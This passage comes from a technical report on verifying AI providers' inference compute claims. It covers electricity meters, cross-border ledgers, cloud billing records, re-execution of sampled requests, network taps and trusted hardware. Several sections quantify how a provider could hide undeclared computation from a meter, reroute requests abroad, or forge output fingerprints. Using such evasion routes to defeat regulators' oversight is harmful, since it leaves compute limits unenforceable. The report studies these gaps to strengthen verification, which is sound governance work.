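The first country's regulator sees 4 gigawatt-hours. If it knows the energy per operation at each site, it can work out that A and B performed 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model's worldwide total is at least that. It can therefore reject a claim that the total was at most 5 × 10²⁴. It cannot confirm a claim that the total was at most 10²⁵, or reject any claimed minimum, however high, because C might have performed any number of operations.

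Knowing how many chips C has would help. If C has 5,000 Nvidia A100s, they cannot perform more than about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at their peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. The worldwide total would then be at most 9.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the ceiling of 10²⁵, so the regulator would not need a meter at C. But the A100's peak rate is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise the limit on the worldwide total to about 13.5 × 10²⁴, above the ceiling. The regulator would need reliable information about both the number of chips and the arithmetic format they used, from a country where it has no inspectors.

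Under these conditions, the provider could easily avoid a national limit on inference by sending more requests to C. The first country's meters would show a fall even though total inference had not changed. Ordinary routing software could cause the same fall during a busy week, so the fall would not be evidence of evasion.

### Why the kilowatt-hours cannot be added and converted once

If the second country also installed a meter, the two regulators could add their readings and get 5.2 gigawatt-hours. At site A's 2 picojoules per operation, that total would correspond to 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and at site C's 6 picojoules, 3.1 × 10²⁴. The simple average of the three sites' figures, 4 picojoules, gives 4.7 × 10²⁴, which is 24 per cent too low. The correct average is about 3.06 picojoules, but to calculate it the regulators would have to know how many operations each site performed, which is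 what they are trying to find out.

The average also changes whenever traffic moves. If the provider shifted half of A's work to B, total energy would rise from 5.2 to 6.2 gigawatt-hours, even though the number of operations stayed the same.

Large providers use different chips in different places. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built by Amazon and Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026. The measurements of energy per operation discussed earlier come from Nvidia chips, so an auditor would need new measurements for sites like these.

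A verifier should convert each site's energy into operations separately, using a range of operations per joule suited to that site's chips and workload, and then add the results. The sum of the low estimates is the minimum for the whole fleet, and the sum of the high estimates is the maximum.

### Counting a request twice, or not at all

Separate reports can also give a wrong total even when every site reports honestly. Suppose A received requests worth 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in the month and forwarded a tenth of them, worth 0.4 × 10²⁴, to C. C also received requests worth 0.32 × 10²⁴ from local customers. B ran everything it received. Each country could ask its sites to report either the requests they received or the requests they ran.

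| Sites A and B report | Site C reports | Reported total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests run | Requests run | 6.12 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Requests received | Requests received | 6.12 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Requests received | Requests run | 6.52 × 10²⁴ | Forwarded requests counted twice |
| Requests run | Requests received | 5.72 × 10²⁴ | Forwarded requests missing |

Either rule works if everyone follows it, but only a count of the requests a site runs can match that site's meter. If A reported every request it received, its figure would include operations that used C's electricity.

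The same errors can arise between companies, as when an agent calls outside models. For example, Claude requests on Bedrock could appear in both Anthropic's and AWS's reports, or in neither. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, so requests commonly involve two companies.

### How much computing a regulator can reach

Erben and colleagues write that around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They conclude that to check providers' figures against cloud companies' data, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments, such as the US government.

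Erben and colleagues' figure probably understates the problem for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts around 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and around 15 per cent in China, leaving about 10 per cent for the rest of the world, including Europe. Erben and colleagues may have mistaken the American share for the non-European one. Newer estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and Chinese chip production, put 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Even if all the rest were in Europe, more than 80 per cent would be elsewhere.

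Erben and colleagues also warn that a developer could evade oversight by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Inference is easier to split because users' requests are independent of each other and can run on different continents, while the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

### Reporting by company, by site or by place of use

If each company reported one worldwide figure, moving requests between countries would not change it. Relatively few reports would cover most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, a developer that rents chips may have no meter readings to support its figure, and no single regulator could inspect every site the figure covers.

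Reporting by site fits both the meters and inspectors' legal powers. In the three-site example, the first country would get a figure it could test, 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, but would learn nothing about C.

Reporting by place of use would count the work done for a country's users wherever it ran. If all the requests that A and B received came from domestic users, the first country's figure would be 5.8 × 10²⁴, including the requests forwarded to C. A regulator concerned with a model's effects on residents might prefer this number, but electricity meters cannot measure it and routing logs do not show it reliably. For example, if an app runs on servers in Virginia and its users live in Spain, AWS's log lists Virginia as the source.

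Site reports are therefore the best starting point. Regulators could add them up to get company totals, and treat place of use as additional information that they cannot check against metered electricity.

### What a common ledger would need

To combine site reports across borders, regulators would need a shared ledger with one list of sites and another of requests. Each site's entry would give its country, owner and operator, the number and type of its chips, its meter readings, and the range of energy its work uses per operation. Each request's entry would give the model, the token counts, the site that received it and the site that ran it.

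Each request would also need an identifier that stayed the same as it passed between companies. If a request failed in one region and started again in another, the ledger would need an entry for each attempt, because both attempts used electricity. All sites would have to use the same clock, or a request forwarded at midnight on the last day of the month could be counted in both months or neither.

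Only the site that ran a request would count its operations, but both sites would record the transfer. If A's records showed ten million requests sent to C and C's showed nine million received, inspectors would know to examine the transfers between them. Customs data already allow this kind of check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with chip smuggling. The check is weaker when one company runs both sites, since it could alter both records.

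At the estimate cited earlier of 2.5 billion requests a day, ChatGPT alone would add 75 billion entries a month. Sites could instead submit hourly totals and keep the individual entries for inspectors to sample. The entries would not need to include what users wrote, and AWS's default logs already leave that out. But the entries would still show which customers used which models and when, and companies and governments may be unwilling to share that information across borders.

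The second country would also have to cooperate, or the provider would have to supply C's records itself. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version for training, in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance. This could also work for a worldwide ceiling on inference if regulators treated the claim as unverified until the provider produced meter readings from every site on the list.

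## How much undeclared computing could a trusted meter miss?

Even a perfect meter on a chip's power supply could miss undeclared computing, because the verifier does not know exactly how much energy the declared work should have used. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that for an A100 chip, the verifier could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared number format. Further checks and assumptions could lower this limit to 0.059 times capacity, but that figure depends on observing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet do reliably.

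### What the verifier takes for granted

The calculation assumes a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with. It also assumes that the provider did the declared work in the declared number format. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so the verifier needs a separate check.

The second assumption matters a great deal because the verifier has to allow up to 2.19 picojoules for every declared operation, while a hidden operation may need only 0.51. Each declared operation that never ran would leave enough energy for about four hidden ones.

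The provider controls everything else, and the verifier knows only the total energy.

### How much energy could go unexplained

The verifier first works out the most energy an honest provider could have used. In the A100 experiment described earlier, an fp16 operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the chip's overhead was between 59.8 and 101.0 watts after allowing 5 per cent for sensor error. If the metered total is no higher than the declared work would use at the top of both ranges, the verifier has no grounds for suspicion.

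But the declared work and the overhead may really have been at the bottom of their ranges. The difference is energy that the verifier cannot account for:

unexplained energy = (2.19 − 1.10) pJ × declared operations + 41.2 W × length of the period

One A100 running at its fp16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second can perform 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations in 30 days. If the provider declares 42 per cent of that, or 3.4 × 10²⁰, the first term is 103 kilowatt-hours and the second is 30, so 133 kilowatt-hours could go unexplained.

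To convert this energy into a number of hidden operations, the verifier has to assume that each operation used as little energy as possible. The lowest figure Kimpson and colleagues measured for an added operation was 0.51 picojoules, for 8-bit integers. The 0.786 picojoules given earlier for the same arithmetic is higher because it is an average that includes a share of the power the chip draws anyway. At 0.51 picojoules each, 133 kilowatt-hours is enough for 9.4 × 10²⁰ hidden operations.

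The same calculation works for any level of declared work. If *h* is the declared utilisation, the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, then the energy limit, as a multiple of capacity, is

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2 W/(0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 2.14*h* + 0.26

The first term holds only if the verifier knows the number format. Otherwise, the range for declared work would run from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules and the multiplier of *h* would be about 37 instead of 2.14, so the energy reading would rule out very little.

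### How much machine time is left

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work that takes up 42 per cent of capacity needs at least 42 per cent of the period, even at the peak rate, which leaves at most 58 per cent, or about 17 days. The A100's published peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in fp16, so the free time could hold up to

machine-time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

times the chip's capacity. This can be more than 1 because capacity counts operations in the slower declared format.

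Hidden work has to fit within both the energy limit and the machine-time limit, so the smaller one applies. As declared work increases, the energy limit rises, because more energy is in doubt, and the machine-time limit falls. A provider can therefore hide the most work when the two limits are equal. Setting 2.14*h* + 0.26 equal to 2 × (1 − *h*) gives *h* ≈ 0.42 and a limit of about 1.16.

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Machine-time limit | Smaller of the two | Hidden work as a multiple of declared work |
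|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37 | 1.90 | 0.37 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

A verifier could work out the machine-time limit without a meter, using the number of chips and their published speed. The meter lowers that limit only when the provider declares utilisation below 42 per cent. At 10 per cent, for instance, the limit falls from 1.80 to 0.47. Even then, hidden work nearly five times the declared work could go undetected.

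The limit of 1.16 is a theoretical worst case. An experiment by Kimpson and colleagues showed that hidden work of at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity can go undetected, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

### What would narrow the limit

The researchers then added more checks and assumptions one at a time, so each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

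| Added condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Trusted meter and checked number format | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of the declared work, with the clock speed and memory use observed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured transformer blocks | 0.071 |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

The verifier can re-execute the declared work on its own chips and measure the energy that the work needs, instead of allowing for the whole range. It then only has to allow for the difference between its chips and the provider's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which lowers the limit to 0.34. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different makers, the limit would be about 0.54.

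This works only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the provider's chips. Otherwise its measurement may be off by a factor of about 1.5, which the researchers assume for differences in voltage, and the limit goes back up to roughly 1. Re-execution would then add almost nothing to the check on the number format.

The researchers mention three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could certify its own readings, the facility could lock its clocks by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the chip's emissions. They think none of these can be deployed today. The limit of 0.34 and the lower limits are therefore estimates of what verifiers could achieve with better tools.

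The step to 0.071 is different because it assumes something about work that the verifier cannot observe. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros. In the earlier test on a layer of a real language model, each added operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same unexplained energy would power only a fifth as many operations. But the researchers tested just two configurations of one layer, and they caution that other useful computing may need less energy.

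The 41.2-watt range for overhead includes the case of a chip that no program has started to use. The last step excludes that case, because a chip busy with declared work can't be in that state. This narrows the range to 31.3 watts and lowers the limit to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of what is left. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel on site, the limit would fall to 0.030.

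### What this means for a ceiling

A verifier does not always need the lowest of these figures. Suppose a provider with 10,000 A100s claims to have performed at most 10²⁵ operations in 30 days and declares 3.4 × 10²⁴, which is again 42 per cent of capacity. If the results for one chip hold for all of them, the provider could have performed up to another 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations without the meter revealing them. The total could be 1.28 × 10²⁵, so the verifier cannot confirm the claim.

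With re-execution and a known clock speed, the limit on undeclared computing at this utilisation is about 0.30 times capacity, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total would be at most about 5.8 × 10²⁴, well below the ceiling. The verifier would not need to assume what kind of work the provider might be hiding.

### The missing test of clock speed

Kimpson and colleagues did not measure the factor of 1.5 for clock speed, but studies of energy saving suggest it is about right or slightly low for real inference.

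*AdaptShift* (2026), a system that adjusts a chip's clock while a model serves requests, used 20.0 to 40.2 per cent less energy than Nvidia's default settings, producing up to 1.67 times as many tokens per joule. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) fixed an H200 chip's clock at lower speeds and cut the energy used for decoding by up to 32 per cent, with less than 1 per cent loss of speed. That saving yields nearly 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. Both results compare the default with a more efficient setting, so the full range open to a provider could be wider.

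*GreenLLM* (2025) measured a 14-billion-parameter model on A100s and found that both prefill and decode used the least energy at a middle clock speed rather than the slowest. The best speed differed between the two phases, so a verifier would have to test a range of speeds for each kind of work instead of only the slowest and fastest.

The verifier also cannot easily infer the clock speed from the power reading, because a low reading could come from either a slower clock or a lighter load. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), the average power of an H100 serving three small models rose from 184 to 535 watts as its clock speed increased.

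If a lower voltage reduced the minimum energy per operation by a third for both declared and hidden work, the formula would give a limit of about 1.5 instead of 1.16. This is a rough upper estimate, because a lower voltage also slows the chip, leaving less capacity for hidden work.

### Why real inference probably loosens the limit

The twofold range for fp16 comes from multiplying large matrices. In inference, energy per operation varies much more, mainly because of decoding.

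Ma and colleagues found that increasing the batch on the H200 from 1 request to 32 cut energy per token more than twentyfold for answers of about 1,000 tokens. Each token takes about the same number of operations at any batch size, so energy per operation must have fallen by about as much. Their software left the chip idle between steps, which may exaggerate the effect, but other studies of batching have also found differences far greater than twofold.

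The energy per operation also depends on the length of the answers. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, an H200 ran a model with about a billion parameters on 16 prompts at a time, each about 4,000 tokens long. When the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72. But by the formula for operations given at the start, the energy per operation rose from about 7 picojoules to about 30, because decoding made up more of the work.

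A verifier who did not know the length of the answers would have to allow for that whole range. With the A100's figures for everything else, the multiplier of *h* in the energy limit would be about 45 instead of 2.14. The energy limit would then exceed the machine-time limit once declared utilisation passed about 4 per cent, and above that level the meter would add nothing to a count of the chips. This example combines measurements from two chips and uses a very small model, so the exact numbers mean little. But it suggests that a limit derived from matrix multiplication is too optimistic for a service whose requests the verifier knows nothing about.

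Re-execution would help more for inference than for matrix multiplication, because it would replace a much wider range with a measurement. The verifier would need to reproduce the batch sizes and request lengths as well as the model.

### Differences between chips of the same model

The A100s that Kimpson and colleagues compared agreed closely, which gives some support to the assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules between the verifier's chips and the provider's. However, four chips in one cluster are a small sample.

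Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, timed the same matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia chips in Meta's data centres. Times on supposedly identical hardware varied by 1.64 to 14.04 per cent, depending on the multiplication and the chip generation. Clock speeds in most of the A100 runs fell within a 500-megahertz range, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power. In repeated runs, the software's temperature limits caused 76 per cent of the clock changes, so the clock speed can change without any decision by the provider.

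These differences are in time. Energy per operation probably varies less, since a slower chip also draws less power. If energy per operation did vary by 14 per cent, the difference would be about 0.3 picojoules at the top of the fp16 range, and the limit after re-execution would rise from 0.34 to 0.66. The verifier could reduce this problem by measuring a random sample of the provider's own chips.

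### From one chip to a building

All the measurements behind the limit come from one chip model, Nvidia's A100, and its built-in energy counter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's counter, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5 per cent tolerance from the documentation for much older chips. A real audit would use an external meter, which also records energy lost in conversion and used for cooling. These additions make the overhead less certain, which raises the limit.

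A steady error in the meter would have the same effect. For a chip drawing 400 watts, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 4 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that could power hidden work equal to another 2.5 per cent of the chip's capacity.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors at a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Meta compared the readings from the racks' power supplies with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the panels that feed the racks, and found that the power supplies' readings were consistently too high. It now corrects the rack readings to match the panels. Nobody had tampered with anything, but a verifier who relied on the uncorrected readings would have started from a total that was too high.

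The chips account for about 70 per cent of the power that Meta planned for each rack. The other 30 per cent, for processors, network equipment, fans and losses, comes to about 407 watts per chip. If the verifier knew that amount only to within a range of 10 per cent, the uncertainty would be 41 watts per chip, as much as the entire overhead range in the A100 study. But the newer chip has far more capacity, so 41 watts would matter less relative to that capacity. A meter on the whole building would also measure the power used for cooling, which at this site sometimes briefly exceeded the planned amount in summer.

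Honest operators also change the settings that determine energy per operation. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce performance by only 5 per cent, so the same work would take about 12 per cent less energy. Meta first planned a limit of 960 watts, then raised it to 1,020 after testing. After such a change, a verifier would need to measure the energy use of the declared work again.

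Nobody has yet derived the limit for a whole facility. If all the chips are identical and use the same number format, the formula for one chip scales up, because both limits are linear in declared utilisation. Real sites have several kinds of chip and use several number formats, and the provider decides how to spread the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave that case as an open question.

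### Where the limit is too pessimistic

The calculation overstates how much a provider could hide. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and the researchers have not shown that a chip can do this. It also uses published peak rates, which real programs rarely reach. Using the rates that the researchers' own programs achieved lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.91.

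The limit also depends on whether the verifier is worried about hidden training or hidden inference. For hidden training of an advanced model, the researchers think it reasonable to assume 16-bit arithmetic, because they don't consider 8-bit integers workable for such training. The limit then falls to 0.66, or to 0.23 with re-execution. The same assumption can't be made for hidden inference, because finished models are routinely run in 8 bits.

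The calculation uses only total energy, not how power changes from moment to moment. Kimpson's H200 recordings showed that these changes can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, but not how much. Even if a verifier could use them to rule out hidden training, it would still not know how much undeclared inference had taken place.

For decoding, the largest overstatement may come from the estimate of free machine time. A service that uses 5 per cent of its chips' arithmetic capacity can still keep their memory busy for much of the month, yet the formula treats 95 per cent of the month as free. A verifier who knew how long the declared work occupied the chips could justify lowering the limit, but the meter's total doesn't provide that information.

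## Which other records and checks would have to accompany the meter?

The limits on hidden computing calculated for the A100 hold only if other evidence shows that the declared work ran. AI providers and cloud companies already have some of that evidence in their accounts. Other checks, such as rerunning samples of the work or recording a data centre's network traffic, would require new equipment and agreements about who may see what.

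### Comparing independent estimates

The easiest check is to estimate the same quantity in several ways and compare the results. For training, Erben and colleagues would compare an estimate based on the chips and their utilisation with one based on the model's size and number of training tokens. A regulator could add a third estimate by inferring the chips' running hours from energy consumption. Figures reported honestly can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap above tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

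Inference is a continuing stream of calls of very different lengths, whereas a training run has a beginning, an end and a planned amount of data. This difference weakens all three estimates. The parameter-based figure needs the context length of every call. The hardware-based figure depends on utilisation, which varies so much in inference that a wrong guess could by itself produce a tenfold gap. Energy is also a poorer guide to chip-hours, because chips waiting for users draw less power than chips in a training run. The tenfold rule would therefore flag honest providers unless the auditor first measured how efficiently each service ran.

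Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based figure for training, partly because it reveals less about a model's design. For inference, it is probably better to count the required operations, because complete records of calls give a much better count than a guess at utilisation.

Auditors of inference can, however, compare metered energy with declared operations every week. If a service used 5 picojoules per declared operation for six months and then 7, the provider would have to explain the extra 40 per cent. Longer contexts or a new model might account for it. But the weekly comparison would not expose a provider that had hidden the same proportion of its work from the start, because the hiding would not cause a jump in energy per declared operation.

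Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence if they share a source, as when a provider in the EU calculates its energy figure from its computing resources. The energy-based estimate is independent only if the meter reading comes from someone other than the provider.

### Cloud companies' records

Many AI companies rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) examines which of these records a regulator could use, drawing on privacy policies and interviews with cloud companies.

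| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips rented, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic of a group of servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, by changing its programs, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, in the same way |
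| The customer's code and data | No, they usually cannot inspect it | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but they give only an upper limit on the computation performed. If a customer that rented 1,000 A100s for 30 days claims 4 × 10²² operations, the claim may be true because its service was lightly loaded, or the customer may have done up to 20 times as much in a 16-bit format. Records of how busy the chips were would narrow the range. Heim and colleagues also suggest using power readings to narrow it, but caution that power does not rise in proportion to performance.

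These records are useful because they come from a second company, which has its own reasons to count correctly. That benefit disappears when the cloud company and the AI provider are the same, as with Google's own models. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to such companies too, so that none could avoid them by classing the work as internal, but the regulator would then be checking one department's figures against another's. Close partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies cause a milder version of this problem, and Erben and colleagues accept that cloud records may be less valuable in both cases. The auditor would have to rely more on outsiders' records, such as the electricity company's meter and chip suppliers' sales.

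The proposal also leaves a gap for inference, because it covers companies that rent out computing hardware but not services that sell access to a ready-made model. Customers of these services buy tokens, not chip time, so their bills show no chip-hours.

### Running a sample of requests again

For re-execution, the provider has to store the full input, output, model version, settings and seed for every request that the verifier might sample. The seed is a number from which software generates the model's random choices between likely tokens. If the stored inputs include the tools' results, the verifier can re-run an agent's model calls one by one without repeating a web search that might now return something different.

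The sample can be fairly small. If one declared request in a hundred never ran, and every fake would fail the test, a random sample of *n* requests has a 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> probability of missing all the fakes. For 300 requests that is about 5 per cent, whether the provider served a million or a billion. The verifier should make each request's chance of selection proportional to its declared operations, because a few long agent calls can account for much of the total and a cheating provider would gain most by inventing those.

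However, honest runs do not always match. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly, and the order can depend on which other requests are in the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent to the same model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers.

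One remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues would record the seeds, re-run whole batches instead of single requests, and convert models to integer arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not matter. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the programs on the chips and the software that schedules requests must both be repeatable, because an error in either can change the output. The software in *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens in the usual way, replays them in fixed-shape batches, and releases them to the user only if the two versions agree. An auditor would have to allow for the extra computing in the replay when comparing required operations with the meter reading.

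The other remedy is to accept small differences and measure them. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into its own copy of the model. This shows which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's text up to that point, so one mismatch does not spoil the rest of the comparison. Each possible token gets a score:

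score = model's raw preference + temperature × random number from the shared seed

The temperature setting controls how random the answers are. The verifier subtracts the score of the provider's token from the score of the token it chose itself. The difference is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding changed the choice between tokens with close scores, and usually large if the tokens differ for another reason. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware.

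More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. About 300 output tokens were enough to distinguish a model with its parameters compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The test is less sensitive when the verifier has to accept several kinds of hardware. When the honest runs came from both A100 and H200 chips, a small increase in temperature was hard to detect in one of the two models tested.

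### What a match proves

A match shows that the output is what the declared model would have produced from that input and seed. This only partly checks the number format assumed in the meter calculation, because a chip can store parameters in 4 bits and still multiply them in 16.

A match also does not show how many operations the chips executed. *Vosti* points out that a server can produce the same output in many ways. It may reuse cached results or recompute them, and it may have a small model guess several tokens for the large one to check. Re-execution therefore supports only a count of required operations.

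The method checks a finished answer by processing its tokens in parallel, which is often three to five times faster than decoding them one at a time. But parallel processing uses a different amount of energy from decoding, which also makes the method harder to combine with a meter. To get the lower limit on hidden work that re-execution gave for the A100, the verifier would have to repeat the decoding and measure the power it draws.

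A provider could exploit the same difference. Some schemes ask it to send a fingerprint, a compressed record of the model's intermediate results, with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that fingerprints from just two output tokens could reveal 4-bit compression. But they warn that a provider could write the text by any means, run it through the declared model once and produce a perfect fingerprint. This would take much less energy than decoding, and the provider could use the energy saved for undeclared work. A shared seed makes this harder because the text has to match the tokens the model samples with that seed.

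Baker and colleagues describe another trick, in which the provider declares requests whose answers it can predict without running the model. They would counter it by requiring the intermediate results to be reproducible as well. To limit near-identical requests, they would expect the provider to use its cache sensibly. They think padding code with unnecessary computations is the hardest of these tricks to detect.

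### Recording the network traffic

Re-execution covers only the requests on the provider's list. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a connection, could help show whether the list is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that captures all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A separate cluster would replay the recorded inputs and check the outputs.

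Such a tap would be particularly useful for agents whose software runs on the customer's computer, because every model call, including those made by subagents, then crosses the connection. If the provider runs the whole agent in its own building, only the first request and the final answer may cross. Inference that produces training data may never leave the building. The proposal places no limit on what people could hide in the text of incoming prompts.

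Taps inside the data centre would reveal more but are much harder to build. According to Baker and colleagues, connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, and those between chips carry around ten times as much. A tap would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Tapping the links between chips would also require modifying proprietary hardware. Even with the data, nobody yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared programs.

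### Signed readings and trusted hardware

A chip could cryptographically sign each of its power or clock readings, so the auditor would know which chip a reading came from and that nobody had altered it afterwards. A signed clock speed would be especially useful alongside re-execution. But a signature cannot correct a badly calibrated sensor or reveal that someone has bypassed it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the technology for trustworthy readings is still missing.

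Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, can certify which program they are running. An auditor could use this to identify the model a chip was serving, which is impossible from a power reading. Ansari rates them as a near-term option for inference. Nvidia already documents a version for its H100 and B200 chips, and Google's cloud business offers protected machines. However, none of the four vendors in the study provides this protection through the service customers use to query models. Ansari expects hardware certificates for individual outputs to need roughly five to ten years of research.

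*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more hopeful assessment of a secure processor added beside an existing chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and the paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for trusted hardware. They prove mathematically that a computation took place while keeping the model secret, but they are slow. One system cited by Karvonen and colleagues takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters, or roughly three days for a 100-token answer. Another obstacle is that a "hollow" model passed such proofs with little computation in research cited by Kimpson and colleagues.

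### How many sensors, and who may read them?

Baker and colleagues think keeping the margin of error small may require one sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. For comparison, they cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Measuring a single chip precisely might also require changing the server so that the sensor could sit between the chip and its power supply.

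Fewer sensors would be enough if the parties accepted a wider margin. In racks like the ones Latif and colleagues studied, which hold five eight-chip servers each, using one sensor per rack would cut the number of sensors fortyfold. A few standard meters could cover an entire building, but the margin would be wider still. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to suit the early years of an agreement best, because a small undeclared share of computing will matter more as AI needs less compute to reach a given capability.

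Inspectors would also have to look for electricity that bypasses the meter, through a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator. They could compare the reading with the site's wiring, cooling equipment and heat output. These checks would not find a data centre that the provider has left off its list, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. It notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new technology. Staff could also provide information, and more than a thousand people are listed as contributors to Google's Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, although a small and loyal team might still keep a secret.

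Providers have good reasons to restrict what inspectors see. Kimpson and colleagues note that detailed measurements of magnetic signals from chips can expose a model's design. Baker and colleagues would borrow from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read their instruments on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could open a random selection of the instruments to check for unauthorised functions. Re-execution needs stronger protection because it uses the model itself. The verifier would supply and operate the chips, while the provider would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

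Storing users' prompts is a separate problem, since some customers pay for or negotiate services that keep no record of what they write. Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods, local storage, and letting large customers keep their own logs. The provider could also send the verifier a hash of each request, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the provider would keep only those requests. They estimate that storage would cost around 0.01 per cent as much as the inference.

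### A public observatory for chip readings

A more modest proposal is to start with publicly funded computing centres. They would publish their chips' own readings of power, temperature and clock speed in a shared archive, with labels identifying the work. Leading AI companies have enough chips but would probably not release labels, while most academics could release labels but don't have enough chips. Public projects that train open models could offer both. One candidate is Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Researchers used it to develop the open model Apertus.

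The inspiration is Galmon, a volunteer network that tracks Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. But satellites broadcast to everyone, whereas chip readings leave a data centre only if the operator releases them, and the operator could forge them or replay old ones. A voluntary scheme would attract the organisations that worry regulators least, and a company might cite its membership to argue against stricter checks.

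Supporters reply that the aim is to build common reference data, not to police the participants. The idea is useful for that purpose, especially if the centres also recorded inference. Auditors lack metered data from long agent sessions and have to guess the joules per operation, which an archive could supply. The archive would still need external meters at some sites, because the chips' own sensors have calibration errors.

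### The least evidence for each claim

Ceilings and totals require the most evidence, because someone also has to rule out undeclared work. If the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would first request clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and seek more intrusive access only if that failed.

The table lists the least evidence that could test each kind of inference compute claim.

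| Claim | Smallest set of evidence that could test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "This site performed at least *X*" | To refute it: a trusted meter and a list of chips. To support it: request records, the model's architecture and re-execution | Padded or duplicated work |
| "This site performed at most *X*" | A verified list of chips, if they could not exceed *X* at their fastest rate. Otherwise: that list, a trusted meter, request records, re-execution and the chips' clock speed | No reliable way to observe clock speed yet |
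| "The company performed at most *X* worldwide" | The same evidence from every site, plus chip tracking and inspections to find missing sites | Sites in countries that do not cooperate |
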